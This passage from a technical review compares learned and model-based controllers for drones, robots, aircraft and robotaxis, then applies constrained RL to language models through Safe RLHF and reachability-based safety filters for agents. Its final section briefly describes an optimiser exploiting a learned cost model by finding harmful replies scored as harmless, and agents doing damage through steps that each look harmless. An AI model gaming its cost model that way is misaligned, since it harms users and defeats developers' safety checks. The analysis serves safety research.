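The model-based controllers were faster than the RL policy where their model was nearly right, but they crashed more often everywhere. The fastest path uses all the available thrust, leaving none to correct errors, though engineers can hold some back. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit succeeded every time on the real drone, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. That is 14% slower than the RL policy but more reliable, so which is better depends on how bad a crash would be.

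Song and colleagues then tested whether RL had won because it is better at optimising. They trained an RL policy to minimise the same tracking objective as MPC. MPC followed the path more closely in both simulators, so RL was the worse optimiser. Both controllers failed when the physics became realistic.

The other possibility was that RL had been optimising something better. Song and colleagues trained two policies with the same RL algorithm, one to track the fastest path and one to maximise this reward at each step:

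r = (previous distance to the gate) − (current distance) − 0.01 × (rate of rotation)

A drone that gets 0.2 m closer to the next gate while rotating at 5 radians per second receives a reward of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, where 0.05 is the penalty for rotating. A collision subtracts 10. In the realistic simulator, the policy trained with this reward passed every gate, while the one trained to track the path failed. Neither policy had trained with randomly varied physics, so such training can't explain the difference.

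The timetable is a large part of the problem. If a drone flying at 20 m/s falls a tenth of a second behind, its reference point is two metres ahead of it. The controller minimises tracking error, so it tries to catch up and may cut a corner and hit the frame of a gate. The policy trained on gate progress has no timetable to follow, so it can continue from where it is.

Standard MPC can't easily optimise this reward, because its solvers need smooth and preferably convex objectives. Song and colleagues conclude that RL's fundamental advantage is its freedom to optimise the task directly. Their experiment is good evidence that RL has this advantage over tracking a precomputed path, but weaker evidence that it has the advantage over model-based control in general, because they did not run the same test on contouring control.

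### A predictive controller with a tunnel

Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024) improved contouring control in *MPCC++*. They required the drone to stay inside a tunnel that narrows at each gate, corrected the drone model with flight data, and replaced hand tuning with Bayesian optimisation. Over 600 simulated flights of three laps each, the tuner searched for the settings that gave the shortest average lap time, with a penalty for steps at which the solver failed. The controller still optimised a smooth objective while flying, but the tuner chose that objective for its effect on lap time. Model-based control thus gained some of the ability to optimise the task directly, which Song and colleagues had credited to RL.

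These are the results on the real drone, including the hand-tuned version from Song and colleagues' study:

| Controller | Lap time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, tuned by hand | 5.54 s | 50% |
| Contouring control, tuned automatically | 5.67 s | 59% |
| MPCC++ with the simple drone model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| MPCC++ with the corrected model | 5.38 s | 100% |
| RL | 5.35 s | 85% |

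Automatic tuning alone made little difference, and most of the improvement in reliability came from adding the tunnel. The RL figures are identical to those of Song and colleagues, so Krinner and colleagues probably copied them instead of flying the policy again. The perfect score also comes from only ten flights, and a controller that completes 85% of its flights would complete ten in a row about one time in five.

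*MPCC++* also contains a proof that the drone always stays in the tunnel. Krinner and colleagues use the standard argument for recursive feasibility, requiring each plan to end on a precomputed lap that the drone could repeat forever, which serves as the terminal safe set. As printed, though, the condition fixes only the drone's position at the end of the plan, while the standard argument also needs its speed and orientation.

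The controller on the real drone did not have the hard constraint that kept it inside the tunnel. Because of model errors, the drone could drift slightly outside, leaving the solver without a solution, so Krinner and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty, log(1 + exp(−100h)), where h is the distance inside the wall in metres. The penalty is about 0.007 at 5 cm inside, 0.7 at the wall and 5 at 5 cm outside. In the classification by Brunke and colleagues, this change moves the controller from the strongest safety level to the weakest. Krinner and colleagues write that it has no practical implications for performance or safety. Their flights are consistent with that, but the safety proof does not apply to the controller they flew.

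Learned controllers still lead in racing. *MonoRace* (2026) describes neural networks trained with deep RL as the state of the art and as increasingly replacing controllers that track a trajectory.

### Three advantages that only one side had

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied a simpler task, in which a simulated quadrotor has to follow a moving target point. Their model-based competitor was a geometric controller, a standard design with two feedback loops. The outer loop computes the acceleration the drone needs. Leaving out gravity, it is

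a = −K_p · (position error) − K_v · (velocity error) + a_d

where K_p and K_v are gains that an engineer chooses and a_d is the target's own acceleration. The inner loop tilts the drone to produce that acceleration. The whole controller has eight adjustable gains, while the networks used to train the RL policy have 275,717 parameters.

Earlier papers had reported that RL clearly beats geometric controllers. Kunapuli and colleagues found that RL often had three advantages that the geometric controller lacked.

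RL adjusts its parameters to maximise the task objective, the score on which researchers later compare the controllers, while engineers usually tune a geometric controller by hand until it seems good enough. Kunapuli and colleagues instead used an automatic tuner to set the geometric controller's eight gains, with the same reward function as RL.

Engineers often choose a drone controller's gains while the drone hovers, partly to avoid crashes, and then keep those gains for fast manoeuvres. Kunapuli and colleagues instead optimised both controllers on the same training data, moving targets that followed smooth looping curves.

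Many implementations of the geometric controller leave out the target's acceleration, a_d, and similar terms for rotation. Suppose the target swings one metre to either side of a point, about once every three seconds, and the gains are K_p = 20 and K_v = 6. Without a_d, the drone accelerates only when it has an error, so it keeps missing the target by up to 20 cm however long it flies. Including a_d makes the error die away. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the next ten points of the path. The geometric controller used these points to calculate the accelerations, and the RL policy received the points as extra inputs.

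In their survey, only one of seven papers on learned quadrotor controllers, on a 2023 system called DATT, gave RL all three advantages over the geometric controller. Three of the papers had no geometric baseline. The other four optimised only the learned controller for the task, but in three of those four, neither controller had trained on moving targets or knew the path ahead.

To measure the effect of each advantage, Kunapuli and colleagues removed them one at a time on a quadrotor with a rigid arm, where the tip of the arm had to follow the target. The errors are root-mean-square averages over 1,000 runs, which give large errors extra weight:

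| Version | Geometric controller | RL |
|---|---|---|
| All three advantages | 14 cm | 12 cm |
| Tuned by hand | 17 cm | not possible |
| Optimised for hovering | 15 cm | 17 cm |
| No knowledge of the path ahead | 32 cm | 41 cm |

Knowledge of the path matters far more than the other two. A researcher who compared the full RL policy with a geometric controller without access to the path would report a gap of 20 cm, but the gap is 2 cm when both have access. Some earlier papers replaced the missing terms with integral control, but that version did even worse, at 35 cm.

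### What remained of RL's lead

On the ordinary quadrotor, the error was 12 cm for RL and 16 cm for the geometric controller. *Leveling the Playing Field* concludes that the geometric controller did better on the reward, but its table shows this only for the drone with an arm, where the geometric controller scored 13.8 out of 15 and RL scored 13.6. On the ordinary quadrotor, RL scored 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4.

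After a large disturbance, the RL controller returns to the target faster than the geometric controller but then keeps a small constant offset, while the geometric controller's error shrinks to zero. Which one has the lower average error can therefore depend on the length of the test. Suppose one controller is a metre off for 0.5 seconds and then stays 10 cm off, while another is a metre off for 0.6 seconds and then has no error. The first has the lower root-mean-square error in a five-second test but the higher one in a twenty-second test.

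Fast recovery helps in some tasks. In a simulated test, the drone with an arm had to catch a thrown ball. With 1.5 seconds to reach it, the RL controller caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 49%. With two seconds, the RL controller caught 99% and the geometric controller 97%.

RL also coped better when the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied at random, even if it had not trained on such variation. But it was much more sensitive to a change in how the motors behaved. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave the drone motors that respond with a delay and have limited thrust, the error of the RL policy trained without these effects rose from 12 to 86 cm, while the geometric controller's error rose only from 16 to 23 cm. After both had trained with the new motors, RL was again slightly more accurate, with an error of 16 cm compared with 18 cm for the geometric controller.

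All of these tests took place in simulation. They are good evidence that earlier papers exaggerated the gap, since many of the comparisons in those papers depended on the same choices, but weaker evidence about which controller would track better on a real drone.

### Tuning by hand and tuning by machine

Researchers always optimise an RL policy automatically for its task, because nobody can set hundreds of thousands of network parameters by hand. But a geometric controller works tolerably with gains that an engineer found in an afternoon, so it is easy to stop tuning there. Researchers also usually know one of the two methods much better than the other, and some take their baseline straight from a commercial drone's firmware. Even when they act in good faith, they can end up comparing the effort spent on each controller rather than the methods themselves.

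Tuning both controllers automatically makes the comparison fairer, but researchers still have to decide what counts as an equal tuning budget. Kunapuli and colleagues trained RL for 200 million simulated steps, which took half an hour because 4,096 drones flew in parallel. Krinner and colleagues gave their tuner 1,800 laps, and it still took significantly longer than RL training because their solver couldn't run in parallel on a graphics processor. Matching the number of laps, the computing time or the cost would each make for a different comparison.

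Human effort is harder to equalise. Krinner and colleagues say that their controller needed considerable engineering to handle delays, solver failures and the conversion of its output into drone commands. RL also involves hidden manual work. Kunapuli and colleagues found it essential to start with a generous tolerance for position errors and halve it every 50 million steps. People also design the reward, and a reward that makes RL learn quickly may not be the best objective for tuning a model-based controller's eight gains.

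Shared software would make strong baselines easier to obtain. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) observes that model-based control researchers have generally preferred custom robot models and solvers. It offers an open-source predictive controller built on MuJoCo, a standard robotics simulator, as a common starting point.

Song and colleagues would treat one of these differences, the choice of objective, as a real advantage of RL. If one method can't use the best objective, giving the other method a worse one would hide that weakness. This is reasonable for the objective that a controller optimises in flight, but it doesn't justify poor tuning, because an automatic tuner can choose the gains of almost any controller to suit the task.

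### Speed, accuracy and hard limits

The experiments mostly measured how fast or accurately a controller flew and how often it crashed in a sample of runs. But a safety engineer would want to know whether it ever crosses a limit under the conditions it might meet.

The two racing policies were trained with a fixed penalty for crashing, the approach that Ray and colleagues had argued against, and with no safety constraint, even on the average number of collisions. In the reward used by Song and colleagues, a crash cancels out ten metres of progress, and the drone also loses whatever reward it would have received in the rest of the run. A policy that maximises this reward will accept some risk of crashing if the extra speed raises the expected total, which is sensible in a race.

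Kaufmann and colleagues use distance from the gate's centre as a safety metric to compare two versions of their policy. A wider margin probably means fewer collisions, but an average margin doesn't show how close the worst pass came to a collision.

The geometric controller's vanishing error is a form of stability, not constraint satisfaction. Near a wall, RL's faster recovery might matter more than the geometric controller's later accuracy, but *Leveling the Playing Field* did not test either controller near one.

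MPCC++ came closest to combining a racing result with a hard limit, but its designers then softened the limit for real flight. *LOONG* (2026), on fast flight among obstacles, strictly requires the planned path to stay inside a corridor of free space, but only for the first part of each plan, because applying the constraint to the whole plan would slow the drone whenever the corridor suddenly narrowed. This is a reasonable way to gain speed, but it does not by itself rule out the dead ends that terminal safe sets are meant to prevent.

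### Learned corrections on a humanoid robot

Legged robots are harder to model than drones, because the forces on them change abruptly whenever a foot lands or slips. Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot*, compared the two approaches on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go1 that had to walk straight ahead. Akki's thesis on this comparison, *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robot Locomotion*, reports that RL withstood pushes better, although it relied heavily on a single joint to do so, and that MPC recovered faster from stumbles. RL's performance dropped on slippery and uneven ground.

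Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, combined the two on the MIT Humanoid, a robot of about 25 kg with 18 motorised joints. A predictive controller replans 100 times a second, and a learned network adds a correction:

joint torque = MPC torque + λ × network torque

where λ sets the size of the correction. To train the network, Jeon and colleagues ran the predictive controller for thousands of simulated robots at once on a graphics processor, which removes much of the speed disadvantage that Krinner and colleagues had described.

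The combination of MPC and RL learned from less data than RL alone and reached a higher reward. It also followed a wider range of speed commands than MPC alone. When commanded to walk at 2.25 m/s while turning sharply, the simulated robot collided with itself under MPC but stayed upright with the learned corrections. On uneven ground, MPC soon failed because it mispredicted when the feet would land, but the robot kept walking under the combined controller. Jeon and colleagues also validated the combined controller on the physical robot.

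RL alone tended to exploit quirks of the simulator and produce physically unrealistic movements. RL specialists often spend a lot of time designing rewards that prevent this, so a comparison that uses a simple reward may understate what RL can do. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) describe a similar problem, in which robots earn a high reward by vibrating their limbs or scooting along on their torsos. To fix this, they keep the reward and add examples from a predictive controller to the policy's training data.

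Jeon and colleagues found that the network's torques generally opposed those of the predictive controller, especially just before a foot was due to land. This helps the robot walk. But the network changes the torques after the predictive controller has planned within limits on joint positions, joint speeds and friction at the feet, so the robot's actual motion may break those limits. A safety filter checks the learned command last, so an engineer who wanted a guarantee for this robot would have to add another check after the network.

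## Records from aircraft and road vehicles

An engineer who wants to use a learned controller in an aircraft or on a public road needs evidence that test pilots, insurers and regulators will accept. Aviation engineers have usually surrounded the learned part with simpler software that they can verify. Robotaxis also rely partly on learned software, but the most important evidence about their safety is now how many crashes they have.

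### A verified backup on board

In run-time assurance, a simple verified controller takes over when an unverified one gets close to a limit. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts:

- The primary controller flies the mission. It can be a neural network, complicated conventional software or a human pilot.
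- The backup controller continuously computes a safe response to the current state.
- The decision logic watches for an imminent violation and chooses which command reaches the aircraft.

Suppose a learned pilot is descending at 100 m/s and the backup can pull up at 40 m/s². The backup needs 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 m to stop the descent. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft can lose another 10 m between checks, so the backup has to take over at least 135 m above the ground. Switching to a backup is one form of safety filter, and like the others it depends on a correct model.

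In Simplex, the backup controller doesn't have to be good at the mission, unlike the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

Researchers have since relaxed the original design. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional version, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version can hand control back, and it retrains the network in the meantime. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's output during operation, so it doesn't have to be verified in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

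*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly. Its main working example is Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the unverified controller it overrides is the human pilot. It is good evidence that run-time assurance works in service, but it doesn't show how often a learned controller would need to be overridden. A monitor of this kind also decides when to disengage a controller, which pilots may be too busy to do. On X-15-3, for example, nobody disengaged the adaptive controller in time.

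### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 modified to simulate other aircraft in flight. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the preliminary contest, in which eight companies entered dogfighting software in simulated knockout tournaments. Developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A, which flew multiple sorties against simulated adversaries.

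Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA counted 21 test flights between then and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

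Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off. DARPA reported that they didn't have to during the dogfights. The aircraft's simulation system also disconnects an experimental controller automatically if the aircraft exceeds preset limits. The safety argument therefore depended on the pilots and the limits, and required no proof about the network before it flew.

Few results have been published. When DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, it did not disclose which side had won. At 95% confidence, 21 flights without a loss cannot rule out losing the aircraft on as many as 13% of flights. That calculation assumes that each flight carried the same independent risk, but the software kept changing between flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the VISTA tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments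 or non-cooperative adversaries. The flights are good evidence that run-time assurance lets engineers try out unverified policies on a crewed fighter, but weak evidence that the policies would be safe without it.

### ACAS Xu and the verification of neural networks

Other researchers have tried to prove properties of the network itself. Their standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to compute a table of the best advice for every situation, which took up more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes.

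Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 adjustable parameters. The networks that Kunapuli and colleagues used to train their quadrotor policy had about 20 times as many parameters.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified these networks in *Reluplex*. Each hidden unit computes max(0, x), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output x. Once a solver fixes which units are on, the whole network is linear, and ordinary linear programming can check a property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver has to rule out most of them without checking each one. For example, the network y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) has four combinations, but one is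 impossible because x can't be below 0 and above 1 at once. In the other three, y is 0, x (with x at most 1) or 1, so y never exceeds 1 for any input. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested for this property advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They proved another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Their method also found that 35 of 36 networks could give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, which should never happen.

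ACAS Xu suited verification research because its networks were small and public and their inputs have a physical meaning, which let engineers state the properties in plain words. An annual competition for verification tools still uses the networks, and newer tools solve the same problems far faster.

However, a property of this kind covers a single piece of advice, while a collision results from a sequence of them. Bak and Tran (2022) checked entire sequences in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows all advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, and they still found cases in which the aircraft collided. The 2017 proofs were correct, but none of them had covered whether the system prevented collisions.

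### A formula for safe distance

The best-known attempt to apply a safety proof to road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. They conceded that no car can avoid every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it. They therefore promise only that a car following the RSS rules will never cause a crash. If every road user follows the rules, no crashes happen.

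For a car driving behind another, the rule is to keep at least the distance

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car accelerates at a until it responds, and then brakes at b_min or harder. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

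Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and speeds up to 21 m/s. It then needs 441/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 400/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the designer assumes that the rear car will also brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 12.8 m. If a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², it hits the stationary car in front at 10.5 m/s even if it kept the full 40.4 m. The formula also takes the positions and speeds as given, so it doesn't cover a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

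### How many miles would be enough?

The rival standard is statistical, and asks whether the car crashes less often per mile than people do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving it would take to find out. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which is F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

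n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, because cars with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting that far without one. A fleet of 100 test cars, running day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

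That figure assumes no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

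Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument for their formula. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists their estimate as 30 billion miles for a 99.9% improvement, and objects that such estimates rely on a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which doesn't use that approximation.

Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that developers could not test self-driving cars over enough miles to prove them safe before release. One company has since driven about that many miles after release, with paying passengers.

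### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of average human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. These are the approximate counts that follow from its published differences:

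| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The first figure partly depends on a correction for human crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo assumes make up 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag and serious-injury figures have no such correction.

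The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes, but chance is unlikely to explain it. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which is still 84% below the human figure. Missing police reports are a bigger concern, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. Results for single cities can also be weak evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and none about 15% of the time.

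The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read each crash report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which closely matches Waymo's own figure. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. The institute did its analysis independently, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo.

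The study behind the announcement, *Rise of the machines*, also separates crashes by who hit whom. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The RSS formula governs the first kind of crash and can do little about the second, so a car can do very well when judged by responsibility and still be in a fair number of crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and judged that the company probably couldn't have prevented most of them.

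### What the critics dispute

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) collects objections from several researchers, the most serious of which is about deaths. Waymo's cars had by then driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they had directly caused. Matthew Raifman of Berkeley pointed out that this is a higher rate per mile than the American average of one death per 80 million miles.

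The calculation isn't quite fair, because it compares Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes with deaths nationally. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure counts one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash. The small numbers are a bigger problem. Two crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so we can't tell from them whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to assess fatal crashes on their own. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that this would take around two billion miles.

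The category "serious injury or death" probably includes both fatal crashes, so most of Waymo's three events may have been deaths. A fall in the combined total is strong evidence that serious crashes are rarer, but it can't show how much of the fall came from fewer deaths.

Another objection is that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the old miles were driven by old versions. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. This would be practical for injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 19 in five million miles, and Waymo at its present rate would have three or four, so a few weeks of driving would be enough to tell the difference. But with resets, the company would never have enough data on deaths.

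Koopman also notes that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for around half of their mileage in California, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car has a passenger. Since the airbag and injury figures fell by the same proportion, empty cars can't explain much of the result.

Some of the criticism concerns the record's scope rather than its accuracy. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan objects that the cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. The human comparison group also excludes freeways, so the comparison is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about freeway driving. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo points to an outside audit of its remote assistance. The crash rate is valid for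 the cars and staff together, but it can't show how the software would perform alone.

The choice of comparison group is also debatable. The average for all drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars account for little of the gap. The group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers and reported that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes with serious injury or death. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong, and it looks implausible on Waymo's published figures. Waymo had three such crashes in 271 million miles, which is about the US rate for road deaths alone. For the claim to be true, New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers would need an even lower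 rate for serious injuries and deaths combined.

The record shows a good deal about injuries, airbag crashes and serious crashes as a group, but only for Waymo on city streets in mild climates. It leaves open questions about deaths, freeways, snow and other companies, and about who is responsible for a crash. For example, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of fatal crashes would include this one, although by that account the Waymo did not start it.

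### Standards in 2026

Aircraft regulators have long required that a failure that would destroy an airliner be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the same calculation as before, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is too many to test directly, so regulators look at how engineers designed and checked the system. Under the main software standard, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and test it thoroughly, though a 2011 supplement allows a formal proof to replace some of the tests. Neural networks fit this standard badly because no requirement corresponds to any one of their 13,000 weights.

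Road standards divide the problem differently. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with systems that cause harm without any fault, for instance because the software misjudges an unusual scene. Most of the documents that apply to learned components leave the choice of evidence partly to the developer:

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 (aircraft) | current version from 2021 | a monitor and backup around a complex function |
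| European and US guidance on machine learning in aviation | published since 2024 | independent checks throughout development |
| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard (aircraft) | still in development in November 2026 | a full development process for learned components |
| IEEE 2846 (road) | published in 2022 | explicit assumptions about other road users |
| UL 4600 (road) | first published in 2020 | a safety case |
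| RAVE checklist (road) | on its way to becoming an international standard | fair comparisons of crash rates |

IEEE 2846 adopted the central idea of RSS. It requires designers to consider, for example, how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set a value. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can draw on proofs, simulations, track tests and road miles. Waymo bases its decision to release software on such a case and later checks the case against its crash record.

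American law requires only some of the data needed for that check. IIHS notes that companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its rivals. *Rise of the machines* also warns that researchers can't keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow.

Crash rates miss some failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the company reported no collisions, so these incidents did not affect its injury figures. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into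 construction sites.

Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the averages show. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that what matters is how often such mistakes happen compared with the human mistakes the cars avoid. That is a good answer about total harm, but "never pass a stopped school bus" is a hard constraint, and a low injury rate doesn't make up for breaking it. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus recall had worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the date on which Waymo said all its cars were running the corrected software.

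## Constraints, filters and proofs applied to language models

The rule about stopped school buses is clear, but developers of language models also have to prevent harms that are much harder to define, such as dangerous medical advice or help with a crime.

The vocabulary of control theory fits a language model fairly well. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy is a neural network that gives every possible token a probability. Constraints are harder, because no instrument measures the harm in a sentence the way a rangefinder measures the distance to a wall. Anyone who applies the theory to a language model has to find a substitute for such an instrument.

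### Safe RLHF and the limit on average cost

Developers usually train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, clear instructions for making a poison help the person who asked but could harm someone else.

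Dai, Pan and colleagues separated the two in *Safe RLHF* (2023) by treating the problem as a CMDP, the standard model of safe RL. The influence is direct here, since several of them also worked on the robot benchmark Safety-Gymnasium. People judged which of two replies was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The first set of judgements trained a reward model R and the second a cost model C. According to the cost model, the probability that people will find reply a more harmful than reply b is

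σ(C(a) − C(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If reply a has a cost of 2 and reply b a cost of −1, the probability that a is judged more harmful than b is σ(3), or about 95%. Comparisons only determine differences between costs, so people also labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. Training pushes the cost of harmful replies above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it, which makes zero a natural limit.

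Ideally, no reply y to any prompt x would have a positive cost, which would be a hard constraint on the learned score. Dai and colleagues considered this intractable to enforce for every prompt and reply, so they limited the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method sets the price of cost during training.

They trained a small open model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful replies fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and people also rated the final model more helpful than the original. Penalizing harm with fixed weights worked less well, much as fixed penalties had in Achiam and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots.

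This is a large improvement, but the constraint guarantees less than the name "Safe RLHF" suggests. Robot benchmarks normally use costs that are never negative, so that safe steps can't offset a collision, but Safe RLHF's costs can be negative. If 98 replies have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of 40, the average is −0.18, and the model meets a limit of zero despite two very harmful replies. The average also covers only the training prompts, and users' prompts may be quite different.

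The scores are also predictions, so the cost model can wrongly score a harmful reply as harmless, and an optimiser that searches for high reward at low cost will tend to find such replies. Even if training met the limit exactly, this would show only that the cost model's average score was within the limit.

### Harm as a future state

Safe RLHF scores one reply at a time. But an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, can do damage through a series of outputs that each look harmless. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore argued in *Human–AI Safety* (2024) that safety assurances must account for the feedback loop between an AI system's outputs and people's behaviour. They worked with Pandya, Bland and colleagues to build safety filters for language model agents based on this argument in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025).

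These filters define failure by what happens in the world. One of the paper's examples is a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, so the margin ℓ is the balance minus that cost. The filter estimates V, the smallest margin that will occur if the agent acts as safely as it can from now on. This is the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, with text outputs in place of motor commands. The agent can't see the true state of the world, so V depends on an internal encoding of its recent observations and outputs.

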